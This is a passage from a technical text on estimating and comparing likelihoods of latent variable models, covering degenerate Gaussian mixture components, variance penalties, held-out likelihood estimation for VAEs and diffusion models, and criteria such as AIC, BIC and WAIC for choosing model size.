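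A jump in likelihood after a restart is another sign. If nineteen runs finish within a nat or two of each other and the twentieth finishes 15 nats higher, the twentieth has either found real structure or collapsed onto a few points. A procedure by Seo and Kim, which Rocci and colleagues review, helps to tell which. It deletes the k observations with the highest likelihood and compares the solutions on the rest. In the five-point example with k = 1, it deletes the point under the spike. The ranking then reverses, because the spiked mixture scores −10.08 on the remaining four points, however small s is, and the single normal distribution scores −7.56.

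A small, tight component may still reflect a real feature of the data, commonly exact repeats. If a third of the insurance claims in a data set are zero, for example, the likelihood runs to infinity as a component narrows around zero. It is then sensible to give zero its own probability instead of a normal density.

### Floors on the variance

The easiest remedy is to discard degenerate runs and keep the best of the others. Chen and Tan (2008) say in *Inference for Multivariate Normal Mixtures* that this works well in one dimension but lacks solid theoretical support. The remedy also relies on recognising the degenerate runs, which is hard when their likelihood is finite.

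A floor on the variances makes the likelihood bounded. For a VAE, this takes one line of code that adds a constant to the decoder's output variances. The constant is hard to choose. With a variance floor of 10⁻⁶, the five-point spike stops narrowing at s = 0.001, but its training total there is −4.79, still far above the single normal distribution's −8.83, so the maximum is still a spike. But a floor that is too high blurs any group that really is tight.

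Asymptotic theory is little help with the choice. *Strong consistency of pseudo-likelihood parameter estimator for univariate Gaussian mixture models* (Lember, Kangro and Kuljus, 2025) cites a proof that the estimate is consistent if every standard deviation stays above exp(−nᵈ). With d = ½ and 1,000 observations, that allows standard deviations as small as 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions* (2013) avoids such constraints, on the grounds that nobody had offered a rule of thumb for setting them.

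An absolute floor also depends on the units. A standard deviation of 0.01 is a centimetre if lengths are in metres and a tenth of a millimetre if they are in centimetres. Hathaway (1985) instead limits the ratio between the variances of different components, which has no units. Rocci and colleagues point out that this constraint is hard to build into EM in several dimensions, and that choosing the limit still takes judgement, because too strict a limit can exclude the correct solution and too loose a one lets spurious peaks back in. The strictest version gives every component the same covariance matrix. Kasa, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-Models*, warn that hard constraints of this sort can produce clusters with the wrong shape or orientation.

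Training likelihoods are also not comparable between papers that used different floors, because when a fit reaches its floor, the floor largely determines the likelihood. For example, halving the minimum standard deviation of a VAE on 500-pixel images raises the highest attainable log-likelihood by 347 nats per image.

### Penalties and priors

A penalty discourages small variances gradually. In one dimension, Chen and Tan's subtracts

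a (v/σⱼ² + log σⱼ²)

from the log-likelihood for each component j, where v is the variance of the whole data set and a sets the strength. As σⱼ shrinks, v/σⱼ² grows much faster than the log(1/σⱼ) that a spike can gain, so the penalised likelihood has a maximum. EM needs only a small change. The M-step for the variance becomes

σⱼ² = (2av + Sⱼ) / (2a + nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the sum of the component's posterior probabilities over the data and Sⱼ is the sum of squared distances from its mean, weighted by those probabilities. The penalty acts like 2a extra observations with the variance of the whole data set. It is equivalent to a Bayesian prior on the variances, and Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari reached the same kind of penalty from that direction.

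In the five-point example, Chen and Tan's weaker setting, a = 1/n, gives a one-member component a standard deviation of 0.76 after one round, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ under plain EM. With 1,000 observations, the standard deviation of such a component is 4.5% of the overall standard deviation under the same setting, and 24% under the stronger a = 1/√n. So in large samples a weak penalty stops the likelihood from running to infinity but still permits rather narrow components.

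Chen and Tan proved that the penalised estimate converges to the truth even if one knows only an upper limit on the number of components. When the exact number is known, the estimate is also asymptotically efficient. The penalty has to shrink relative to the data as the sample grows, and the rate matters. Mallik's version subtracts nλ(log σ)² for each component, plus a similar term for the mean. With this penalty, the likelihood of a component centred on a single point peaks near σ = exp(−1/(2nλ)). If nλ is 0.05, that is 0.00005, so a maximum exists but is useless. If λ stays fixed as the sample grows, the estimate remains biased. Mallik's penalty also pulls σ towards 1 in whatever units the data use, whereas Chen and Tan's target changes with the units.

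*Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions* still uses a penalty like Chen and Tan's, and so does *Component-weighted sparse group LASSO for finite mixture regression models* (2026), where each component is a regression line with its own error variance. Lember and colleagues instead set the weights, for each choice of means and variances, so that the mixture is as close as possible, in squared distance, to a smoothed histogram of the data. A spike of width s then gets a weight roughly proportional to s, which cancels the 1/s in its density. They proved that the estimate is consistent with no floor or penalty on the variances, but only for one-dimensional data. The user also has to choose how much to smooth the histogram.

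In neural networks, people often avoid the problem by fixing one variance for every output, which amounts to training on squared error. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) found much better performance when the variance was learned. Learning one variance for all outputs is a reasonable compromise, since it can approach zero only if the decoder reproduces every training point closely. Collapse is common when each component has its own variance. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) found that 5% to 10% of the components predicted by an existing network had tiny standard deviations when it used three or six components. The paper's own design had no such components with three or six, but 47.88% with twelve, until a penalty on the variances eliminated them.

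*Transcendental Regularization of Finite Mixtures* (Fokoué, 2026) compares EM with a new penalised method on 100 simulated data sets with 20 dimensions and three overlapping components. EM avoided degeneracy in 41% of runs, and the new method did so in 98%. The new method also scored better on held-out data, but it grouped the observations only slightly more accurately and took somewhat longer.

The stability may be real, but the comparison does not show that the new penalty produced it. A run counted as degenerate if the determinant of any covariance matrix was 10⁻⁶ or less, and in 20 dimensions even a component with every variance equal to one half meets that criterion. The penalty, as printed for normal distributions, grows without limit when two components coincide or a weight goes to zero, but not when a single component shrinks onto a point. The algorithm separately adds a small constant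 to every variance, which is an ordinary variance floor.

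## Computing the likelihood of held-out data

A variance floor or a penalty keeps the likelihood finite, but the training score still overstates how well the model fits. An unbiased score requires data that had no influence on the fit. For a Gaussian mixture or probabilistic principal component analysis, a formula gives the likelihood of such data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) requires an estimate of the integral behind log p(x) for every held-out point, and the error from a poor estimator can be larger than the difference between the models being compared.

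### Splitting the data

The usual practice is to divide the data at random into three parts: a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for choosing everything else, such as the size of the network, the variance floor and when to stop training, and a test set for computing the final score. In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) divided MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, into 50,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Related observations, such as frames from one video or visits by one patient, should go into the same part. Otherwise the test set contains near-copies of training points and the test score is too high.

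A test score computed once, at the end, is unbiased, but it becomes biased when people use it to decide what to change. The size of the bias depends on how they select changes. Suppose someone with 10,000 test images tries 100 changes to a model, none of which really helps or hurts. Each change shifts the log-likelihoods of individual images at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, so the measured average effect has a standard error of 0.005 nats. Testing the changes separately and adopting the best one inflates the score by about 0.013 nats. Trying them in turn and keeping each one that raises the score inflates it by about 0.2 nats if the errors are independent. People usually develop models in this cumulative way, so the bias can be much larger than it would be if they picked a single best change.

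### Adding noise to integer data

Digital images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many models treat it as continuous. Such a model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood on held-out images while capturing nothing about what they show, because test pixels are whole numbers too. For example, a model could place a narrow normal spike with standard deviation s on each of the 256 values, independently for every pixel. Its density at a whole number is 0.399/(256s), so each tenfold cut in s adds 2.3 nats per pixel, or about 1,805 nats for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

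Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, explain the standard remedy, which is to add independent noise u, uniform between 0 and 1, to every pixel. Let q be the model's density. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so for any image x

average over u of log q(x + u) ≤ log ∫ q(x + u) du = log Q(x)

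Here Q(x) is the total probability that the model gives to all the noisy versions of x. Averaging both sides over the images shows that the score on noisy data cannot exceed the log-likelihood of Q on the original integers. Since Q(x) is a probability, that log-likelihood is at most zero. With s = 0.001, nearly all the noisy pixels fall between the spikes, and the average score falls to about −42,000 nats per pixel.

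Wu and colleagues then rescaled the pixels to lie between 0 and 1. This adds ln 256 per pixel, or 4,347 nats per image, which is why their scores are positive. On this scale, a model that spreads its density evenly over all possible images scores zero.

Black-and-white images need no noise, because the decoder assigns them probabilities. But Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) warn in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* that papers differ in how they turn grey pixels black or white, and that the choice can change the log-likelihood considerably.

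### Why the estimates come out too low

Most of the estimators for log p(x) rest on one identity. For any distribution q(z) that covers every z the posterior allows,

p(x) = E_q[w], where w = p(x,z) / q(z)

Averaging the weight w over k values of z drawn from q gives p̂, an unbiased estimate of p(x). But log p̂ is a biased estimate of log p(x). For example, if p̂ is equally likely to be 1.9 times the true value or 0.1 times it, its average is exactly right. Its logarithm is off by either +0.64 or −2.30, so on average log p̂ is 0.83 nats too low.

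By Jensen's inequality, the log of any unbiased estimate p̂ of p(x) is on average a lower bound on log p(x). The estimate is also unlikely to be much too high. Since p̂ is never negative and averages p(x), it can exceed ten times p(x) at most one time in ten. More generally, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) state in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that the chance of overshooting log p(x) by more than b nats is below e⁻ᵇ. For 5 nats that is 0.7%, but there is no such limit on undershooting.

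This means that when two estimators are applied to the same model and data, the one with the higher average is almost certainly closer to the true value. The rule doesn't work for comparing models, since one model's estimate may be lower only because its integral is harder to estimate.

### The ELBO and the importance-weighted bound

When q is the encoder's output and k = 1, the average of log w is the evidence lower bound (ELBO) that VAE training maximises. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured how far the ELBO lies below the log-likelihood. To find the causes of this gap, they optimised q separately for each image and compared the result with the encoder's q. The gap that remained after optimisation came from restricting q to normal distributions with independent dimensions. The part that optimisation removed is the amortisation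 gap, which comes from using one network to produce q for every image.

On MNIST training images, the ELBO fell short by 2.8 nats, and the two causes contributed about equally. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell short by 52.2 nats, of which the amortisation gap made up 37.5. The red, green and blue values of every CIFAR-10 pixel had first been reduced to 0 or 1. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) also separates out the part of the shortfall that training the same encoder further would remove.

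Burda and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging k weights before taking the logarithm:

Lₖ = E[log (1/k)(w₁ + … + wₖ)]

They proved that Lₖ never falls as k grows. The average of k weights equals the mean of the averages of all its subsets of k − 1 weights. Again by Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of that mean is at least the mean of the subset averages' logarithms, and taking expectations gives Lₖ ≥ Lₖ₋₁. If the weights are bounded, Lₖ converges to log p(x).

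Burda and colleagues scored their models with k = 5,000. On MNIST, the training score was only 0.62 to 0.79 nats above the test score. For their smaller VAE, the formula p/n gives an optimism of 3.5 nats, since the decoder has about 208,000 parameters and there are 60,000 training images. They saw considerably more overfitting when they trained on one fixed black-and-white version of the images.

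Five thousand draws are plenty if the encoder places them roughly where the posterior is. But if only one draw in 100,000 lands there, all 5,000 will miss the posterior 95% of the time. The weights may then be very similar, so a small variance among them does not show that the estimate is good.

### Kernel density estimates

Some generative models have no encoder. For years, researchers usually scored them by generating many images, centring a narrow normal distribution on each, and averaging the densities at the test image. This kernel density estimate, also called a Parzen window estimate, amounts to importance sampling with the prior as q. It fails badly in high dimensions because so few samples land where the posterior is concentrated. If the posterior occupies a tenth of the prior's range in each of ten latent dimensions, only about one draw from the prior in ten billion lands in that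 region.

Theis and colleagues showed how misleading the scores can be. They grouped the MNIST training images into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster averages as if a model had generated them. These averages scored 313 nats, while real training images scored 243. One likely reason is that an average of several similar digits lies closer to a new digit than any one of them does. The list of averages has a true log-likelihood of minus infinity as a model of continuous images.

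Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014), in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, proposed a better version that averages p(x|z) over sampled latent values, so there is no need to choose a width for the normal distributions. It still converges very slowly. They tried it on three kinds of Boltzmann-type network, for which annealed importance sampling (AIS) gave estimates of −57, −64.1 and −76.5 nats. Their own estimates, using 150,000 samples, were −325, −170 and −132, which ranks the networks in the opposite order. They point out that the sampler moves between the peaks of the distribution especially slowly in well-trained models of this kind, so the estimates can be least accurate for the better models.

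Bengio and colleagues also warn that AIS tends to overestimate the likelihood. This applies to undirected models like these, where AIS estimates the normalizing constant, and dividing by too small a constant makes the likelihood too high. For a VAE, AIS estimates p(x) itself and tends to underestimate it.

### Annealed importance sampling

AIS replaces the single jump from prior to posterior with thousands of small steps. It uses a series of intermediate distributions, each proportional to

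fₜ(z) = p(z) p(x|z)^βₜ

where β rises from 0 to 1. At β = 0 this is the prior, and at β = 1 it is proportional to the posterior. The algorithm for one test point x is:

1. Draw z from the prior and set the weight w to 1.
2. Raise β slightly, from βₜ₋₁ to βₜ, and multiply w by fₜ(z)/fₜ₋₁(z), which equals p(x|z) raised to the power βₜ − βₜ₋₁.
3. Move z with a Markov chain step that leaves the new intermediate distribution unchanged.
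4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

Averaging the final weights of several independent runs gives the estimate of p(x). The small powers in step 2 are what improve on importance sampling from the prior. If two values of z differ by 1,000 nats in log p(x|z), importance sampling from the prior gives them weights that differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. With 10,000 equal steps, each step separates their weights by only 0.1 nats, and the Markov chain may then move the worse z to a better value.

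The expected weight is exactly p(x) even when the chain mixes slowly. Grosse and colleagues explain this by treating the whole path of z as one large latent variable. AIS samples a path forwards from the prior, and the weight corrects for the difference between the distribution of such paths and that of paths that start at an exact posterior sample and run backwards. Slow mixing makes the weights more variable, which tends to lower the log of the estimate.

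AIS takes a lot of computation. For each image, Wu and colleagues ran 16 chains through 10,000 intermediate distributions with 10 small moves at each, or 1.6 million moves in total. They therefore scored most of their models on only 1,000 test images. Starting from the encoder's q instead of the prior gave about the same accuracy with a tenth as many distributions.

### Checking the estimator on simulated data

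A lower bound alone doesn't show how far it is below the true likelihood. Agreement between two methods doesn't prove accuracy either. Grosse and colleagues point out that quite different algorithms can agree, with apparent confidence, on a value that is far from the truth. Adding an upper bound would limit how large the error could be, but upper bounds are harder to get because they require ruling out any other values of z that explain x well, whereas a lower bound only requires finding some.

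Bidirectional Monte Carlo works on data simulated from the model. It draws z from the prior, then x from p(x|z). Because this pair comes from the joint distribution, z is also an exact draw from the posterior given x. AIS can therefore start from that z and run backwards, from the posterior to the prior, and its weights give an unbiased estimate of 1/p(x). The log of this estimate is on average below −log p(x), so its negative gives an upper bound on log p(x). If the forward and backward runs agree to within a nat, the true value is very unlikely to be more than a few nats away.

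The check guarantees nothing about real data, because nobody has an exact posterior draw for them. It is informative to the extent that real observations resemble simulated ones. It can also take too long. Cremer and colleagues got the bounds to within 0.1 nats on MNIST and within 1 nat on their simplified CIFAR images, but could not get them that close in a reasonable time on the original CIFAR-10.

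### Likelihoods of VAEs and rival models on MNIST

Wu and colleagues used these tools to compare the same decoder trained as a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a generative moment matching network (GMMN). A GAN trains the decoder to make a second network classify generated images as real. A GMMN trains it to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between a sample of real images and a sample of generated ones. The researchers trained a small version of each model, with 10 latent dimensions, and a large one with 50.

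GAN and GMMN decoders turn each z into a single image without noise, so they have no usable density. Wu and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise with a fixed variance to the decoders' outputs, and gave the VAEs the same kind of noise. All scores below are in nats per image.

| Model | Training, AIS | Test, AIS | Training minus test | Test, importance-weighted | Test, kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
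| VAE-50 | 1298.8 | 991.4 | 307.4 | 826.3 | 351.2 |
| VAE-10 | 791.0 | 705.4 | 85.7 | 486.5 | 408.7 |
| GAN-50 | 648.3 | 627.3 | 21.0 | – | 300.3 |
| GMMN-50 | 607.3 | 593.5 | 13.8 | – | 277.2 |
| GMMN-10 | 358.9 | 346.7 | 12.3 | – | 262.7 |
| GAN-10 | 346.6 | 328.8 | 17.9 | – | 259.7 |

VAE-50 has by far the largest gap between training and test scores, but also by far the best test score. Training on likelihood inflated the training likelihood, as Goodhart's law would suggest, but it also raised the held-out likelihood. VAE-50 leads GAN-50 by 651 nats on the training images and by 364 on the test images. Choosing a model for its small gap would have meant choosing GMMN-10, which scores nearly 650 nats lower than VAE-50 on the test images.

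AIS is accurate enough for these comparisons. On simulated images, the forward and backward bounds differed by 0.6 to 1.5 nats for five of the models and by 10.0 nats for GAN-50. The GAN-50 figure is less reliable because its simulated images were unrepresentative. Of 100 images, 37 were 1s and only one was a 2, the digit that Wu and colleagues found hardest to model. Even so, an error of tens of nats would not change the ranking. Kernel density estimates give a different ranking, with VAE-10 ahead of VAE-50.

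The added noise might be unfair to the GANs and GMMNs, which did not train with it. To see how much this could matter, Wu and colleagues chose the best noise variance separately for each image, which is more freedom than a real model could have. This raised GAN-50 by 79 nats on validation images, far short of 364. But the form of the noise can matter more than the training method. A VAE whose noise could vary with z and from pixel to pixel reached at least 2,200 nats, partly because border pixels are almost always black.

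### When the encoder overfits

The importance-weighted bound gives VAE-50 a test score of 826.3 nats, 165 below the AIS estimate, even though Wu and colleagues used 200,000 draws per image. For VAE-10 it is 219 nats below the AIS estimate. When they followed VAE-50 through training, the importance-weighted bound on held-out images began to fall after 200 epochs (passes through the training data), while the AIS estimate held steady. The decoder still modelled new images as well as before, but the encoder had overfitted and was getting worse at finding the values of z that explain images it had not seen.

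Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) tested this explanation in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*. They trained a VAE on MNIST until its test ELBO was steadily falling, then froze the decoder at various stages of training and fitted a new encoder to the test images. With the new encoders, the test ELBO hardly fell, so most of the apparent overfitting came from the encoder. Cremer and colleagues found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, for every architecture they tried. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap on training images but overfitted.

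A score based on the bound used for training can make a model look worse or better than it is. The bound is tighter on the training images than on new ones because the encoder was fitted to the training images. The difference between training and test ELBO therefore reflects overfitting in both the encoder and the decoder.

It is legitimate to fit an encoder to test data if the decoder and prior stay fixed, because they alone determine p(x). The encoder is only used to compute an integral, and every choice of q gives a valid lower bound. An alternative that needs less computation than full AIS is to optimise q separately for each test point, which *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes as typically giving a better approximation than the encoder does.

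Lossless compression is an important exception because the encoder is part of the working system. The average length of a compressed file is roughly minus the test ELBO, so the encoder's mistakes make files larger, and the ELBO with the original encoder is the right score. Zhang and colleagues improved this score by training the encoder on an equal mixture of real images and images generated by the decoder, which can produce unlimited new examples.

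Practice has changed little for VAEs. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) uses the importance-weighted bound with 5,000 samples, the same number Burda and colleagues used in 2015, and evaluates the version of the model with the highest validation ELBO. The Wu experiment suggests that selecting by ELBO is risky, because the validation ELBO may peak when the encoder starts to overfit, even if further training would still improve the decoder. Selecting by a tighter bound, computed on a subset of the validation data if necessary, would avoid this.

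In *Learning Latent Variable Models via Jarzynski-adjusted Langevin Algorithm*, Cuin, Carbone and Akyildiz (2025) use weighted samples of the latent variables to estimate the likelihood continually while fitting the model. This makes it easier to compare candidate models. But the estimate is computed on the training data, so it tends to overstate how well the model fits new data and does not replace a held-out score.

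### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a latent variable model in which the latent variables are increasingly noisy copies of x, ending in pure noise. A neural network learns to reverse the noising. The model has its own version of the ELBO, and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that this gives only a lower bound on the likelihood. There is another way to compute it, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out. The trained network also defines a smooth, deterministic flow that carries each data point x₀ to a noise point x_T. If v is the velocity of the flow, then

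log p(x₀) = log p(x_T) + ∫ ∇·v dt

The first term on the right is the log-density of the noise distribution, which has a simple formula. The divergence ∇·v measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart. If they spread out on the way to the noise, they were more tightly packed at the start, so the density at x₀ was higher.

This likelihood is exact in theory and often described that way, but computing it in practice involves two approximations. *Towards foundational LiDAR world models with efficient latent flow matching* (2025), for example, follows the flow in steps of 0.02 and estimates the divergence with random vectors of plus and minus ones. The random vectors add noise but no bias along a given path, because the divergence enters log p(x) directly rather than inside a logarithm. The finite steps can make the result too high or too low, so it is not a lower bound, and a higher figure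 is not necessarily more accurate. A sensible check is to halve the step size and see whether the score changes.

The score also depends on which data the density describes. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) computes the density at the smallest noise level used, so the score is for slightly noisy images, and a different minimum noise level would give a different score. The LiDAR study scores a compressed representation of its laser scans instead of the scans. An encoder that made every number in that representation ten times smaller would add 2.3 nats per dimension to the score without improving anything, so these scores are not comparable between systems with different encoders.

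Text has no natural density because words are discrete. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) represents each piece of text by randomly drawn continuous vectors, computes the density of each draw from the flow, and combines K draws by importance weighting. The logarithm of the resulting estimate is again too low on average, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The paper describes this estimator in an appendix and uses a variational bound for its main results.

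*Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) applies the flow formula to individual weather states to find out how probable an extreme event is. The formula gives the log-density under the fitted model, which may differ from the true log-density. Averaging over a large held-out set helps compare models' overall accuracy, but a model with a good average can still have large errors for rare events, because they contribute very little to the average.

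## Choosing the number of components or latent dimensions

Fitting a Gaussian mixture requires choosing the number of components, K, and fitting probabilistic principal component analysis (pPCA) or a variational autoencoder (VAE) requires choosing the number of latent dimensions. Held-out likelihood can determine these numbers, but data are often too scarce to set any aside, so statisticians have long tried to use the training likelihood with a correction. The correction is needed because the larger model contains the smaller one as a special case, so its maximum training likelihood is always at least as high.

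We return to the observations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and fix every component's variance at 1 so that the likelihood stays finite. A mixture with K components then has K means and K − 1 free weights, since the weights add up to one.

| K | Parameters, p | Maximum log-likelihood | Minus p | Minus (p/2) log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −9.59 | −10.59 | −10.40 |
| 2 | 3 | −8.56 | −11.56 | −10.97 |
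| 3 | 5 | −8.56 | −13.56 | −12.58 |

The best two-component mixture has means at about −1.10 and 1.10 and gains 1.04 nats, although five evenly spaced points hardly suggest two groups. Adding a third component, or any number more, gains nothing further, so the likelihood alone can't distinguish K = 2 from any larger K. With either of the penalties in the last two columns, one component is the best choice. Five observations are far too few for the theory behind the penalties, but the arithmetic is the same with more.

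### AIC and BIC

The two penalties come from the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). If L is the maximum likelihood,

AIC = 2p − 2 log L

BIC = p log n − 2 log L

and the model with the lowest value wins. Dividing by −2 gives the scores in the table, which are in nats. AIC charges one nat per parameter and BIC charges ½ log n, which is the larger charge from eight observations upwards.

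AIC is meant for prediction, and its penalty cancels the expected optimism of a regular model. BIC approximates the Bayesian marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, in which the parameters are averaged out over a prior:

log ∫ p(data|θ) p(θ) dθ ≈ log L − (p/2) log n

The penalty arises because the range of values that fit the data well shrinks like 1/√n for each parameter. With p parameters, the share of the prior that fits the data well therefore shrinks like n^(−p/2), whose logarithm is −(p/2) log n.

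Unlike AIC, BIC is also consistent in many settings, meaning that the probability of choosing the smallest correct model tends to one as the sample grows. If a regular model has one surplus parameter, twice the gain in log-likelihood from that parameter behaves like a squared standard normal variable, so it exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 about 16% of the time, however large the sample. With 1,000 observations, it exceeds BIC's penalty of 6.9 less than 1% of the time.

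Both criteria need a correct count of parameters. In D dimensions each component of an unrestricted mixture has one weight, D means and D(D+1)/2 distinct entries in its covariance matrix, and one weight is redundant, so

p = K(1 + D + D(D+1)/2) − 1

With 18 measurements per observation, a Gaussian mixture with full covariances has 569 parameters for three components and 759 for four. At 1,000 observations, the fourth component must raise the log-likelihood by more than 190 nats to improve the AIC and by more than 656 to improve the BIC. For pPCA with D measurements and M latent dimensions, the covariance has DM + 1 − M(M−1)/2 free parameters, where the last term removes rotations of the latent axes. With 18 measurements, adding a third latent dimension raises this count from 36 to 52.

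### What a surplus component does to the theory

Both penalties, like the formula p/n for optimism, rely on a theory that fails when a mixture has a surplus component, because many parameter values then give the same distribution. The values that fit well occupy a larger share of the prior than n^(−p/2), so BIC's penalty is too large.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, show how far off BIC's penalty can be, using a mixture of two normal distributions whose variances are known to be 1. The model has three parameters (two means and a weight). They simulated 200 data sets per sample size, for sizes from 50 to 100, and computed the evidence for each data set with ten million draws from the prior. They then subtracted the log-likelihood under the true distribution from the log-evidence, doubled the difference, and measured its slope against log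 n. When the data came from two components, the slope was −2.98, close to the −3 that BIC assumes. When the data came from a single normal distribution, the slope was only −1.62, and the theoretical value for large samples is −1.5. So when the second component is surplus, the correct penalty is ¾ log n instead of 1½ log n, which is 5.2 nats instead of 10.4 with 1,000 observations.

AIC, by contrast, can choose too many components. According to the theory that Drton and Plummer review, the log-likelihood gained by fitting surplus Gaussian components can grow like log log n if the parameters are unrestricted. This gain would eventually exceed any fixed penalty, such as AIC's, although log log n is still only 2.6 at a million observations.

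Practitioners use BIC for mixtures anyway, with some justification. Christine Keribin proved in 2000 that BIC is consistent for mixtures under conditions that include component densities with up to five derivatives. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) proves consistency under much weaker conditions, which allow components that are not differentiable, by multiplying the penalty by a factor that grows extremely slowly with sample size. One version of the factor equals 1 for every sample smaller than about 3.8 million, so in practice the modified criterion makes the same choices as ordinary BIC. But a consistent criterion may still need a large sample, and with a moderate one BIC's excessive penalty can make it miss real components.

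### Replacing the parameter count

Sumio Watanabe showed that in singular models, the evidence contains λ log n in place of (p/2) log n, plus a much smaller term in log log n. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, equals p/2 in a regular model. In a singular model it is usually smaller, and it depends on the true distribution. For the two-component mixture above, λ is 3/2 if there really are two components and 3/4 if there is one.

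The right penalty depends on the true number of components, which is the number we are trying to choose. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC handles this circularity by averaging. For a model with K components, it computes the approximate evidence assuming the true number is 1, then 2, and so on up to K, and weights each result by the score of the corresponding model. Each model's score therefore depends on itself, but if we start from the smallest model, we only have to solve a quadratic equation for each new one. The resulting penalty is never larger than BIC's.

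For many models nobody has calculated λ, although an upper bound is often available. In a one-dimensional Gaussian mixture with K components and free variances, λ is at most (K + 2j − 1)/2 if j components suffice. The penalty for fitting five components when three suffice should therefore be at most 5 log n, compared with 7 log n under BIC. Nguyen and Nguyen repeat a complaint that the singular BIC is hard to implement faithfully. Its equations are easy to solve, so the difficulty is in finding λ, which also depends on the prior.

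The singular BIC's milder penalty helped in simulations. Drton and Plummer tested it on a regression in which 15 variables influence 10 responses through five latent dimensions. With 300 observations, the singular BIC selected all five dimensions in the vast majority of 200 runs, while BIC selected three or four in nearly all of them. With 1,000 observations, both were almost always right. On a much-studied set of galaxy velocities, BIC favoured three to five Gaussian components and the singular BIC favoured five or six, which is closer to the result of a full Bayesian analysis. No one knows the right number of groups in these data, so the comparison shows only that the singular BIC approximates the Bayesian result better.

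Watanabe also devised two criteria that need no value for λ. Both require samples from a posterior distribution of the parameters, usually obtained by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the evidence. It draws parameters from a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n, and averages the log-likelihood over the draws. Because the flattened posterior is wide, the average falls below the maximum. The gap is about (p/2) log n in a regular model, which matches BIC's penalty, and about λ log n in a singular model, where WBIC doesn't need λ to be known. In the regression test, WBIC's choices varied more than the singular BIC's. Drton and Plummer attribute part of this to the default prior in the software they used.

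The Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC) has the same aim as AIC. In nats, it is

Σ log E[p(xᵢ|θ)] − Σ Var[log p(xᵢ|θ)]

where both sums run over the observations, and the mean and variance are taken over the posterior of θ. The second sum replaces p. The idea is that a parameter the data can't determine matters only to the extent that changing it changes the fit. In the one-mean example with ten observations and a flat prior, the second sum averages 0.95, close to the single parameter. A surplus component with almost no weight adds very little to it, however many means and covariances the component has.

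### Cross-validated likelihood

Cross-validation compares candidate values of K without a penalty. Analysts divide the data into, say, five parts, fit the model to four of them, and compute the log-likelihood of the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then add up the scores. Doing this for every candidate K shows which one predicts best, with no need to count parameters or assume that the model is regular. However, they have to fit each candidate five times, each time to a somewhat smaller sample. Watanabe proved that, as the sample grows, WAIC approaches the Bayesian version of cross-validation that leaves out one observation at a time.

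*A Novel Multi-view Mixture Model Framework for Longitudinal Clustering* (2026) used five-fold cross-validation to jointly choose the number of groups for each of two kinds of measurement. The true pair scored highest in both simulations, each with 1,000 subjects, but the test was easy. In the first simulation, the true model had two groups of each kind and scored about 10 nats per subject higher than the runner-up. The runner-up had an extra group and should have been able to match the true model almost exactly, so a gap that large probably reflects poor fitting as well as optimism.

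The choice can be much less stable when the candidates have similar scores. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) simulated growing samples from three normal components centred at −2, 2 and 5, and chose K using 50 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data. As the sample grew, the chosen K jumped between values more than it did under a version of BIC that counted one parameter per component. This is expected because a surplus component barely harms predictions, so the curve of scores is nearly flat beyond the right K and small random variations determine where it peaks. A common precaution is to take the smallest K whose score is within one standard error of the best.

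Held-out likelihood is the only one of these tools that works without major changes for choosing the number of latent dimensions in a VAE. The number of network weights means little, and λ is unknown. The likelihood estimator needs as much care as the data split, because kernel density estimates ranked Wu and colleagues' VAEs with 10 and 50 latent dimensions in the wrong order.

### Averaging out the latent variables

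All of these scores depend on p(x), the probability of an observation after averaging over z. Using p(x|z) instead, with z estimated or sampled for each observation, fits a separate value of z to each one, so the number of fitted quantities grows with the sample. People may still use p(x|z) because it has a simple formula and the integral for p(x) may not. In a VAE, the reconstruction term of the ELBO is a score based on p(x|z), and using it alone favours more latent dimensions.

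Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, call p(x|z) the conditional likelihood and p(x) the marginal likelihood. Their marginal likelihood averages over the latent variables only, unlike the evidence, which also averages over the parameters. They warn that many researchers use the conditional likelihood without knowing it. Programs such as Stan and JAGS sample z along with the parameters, so users typically get conditional scores.

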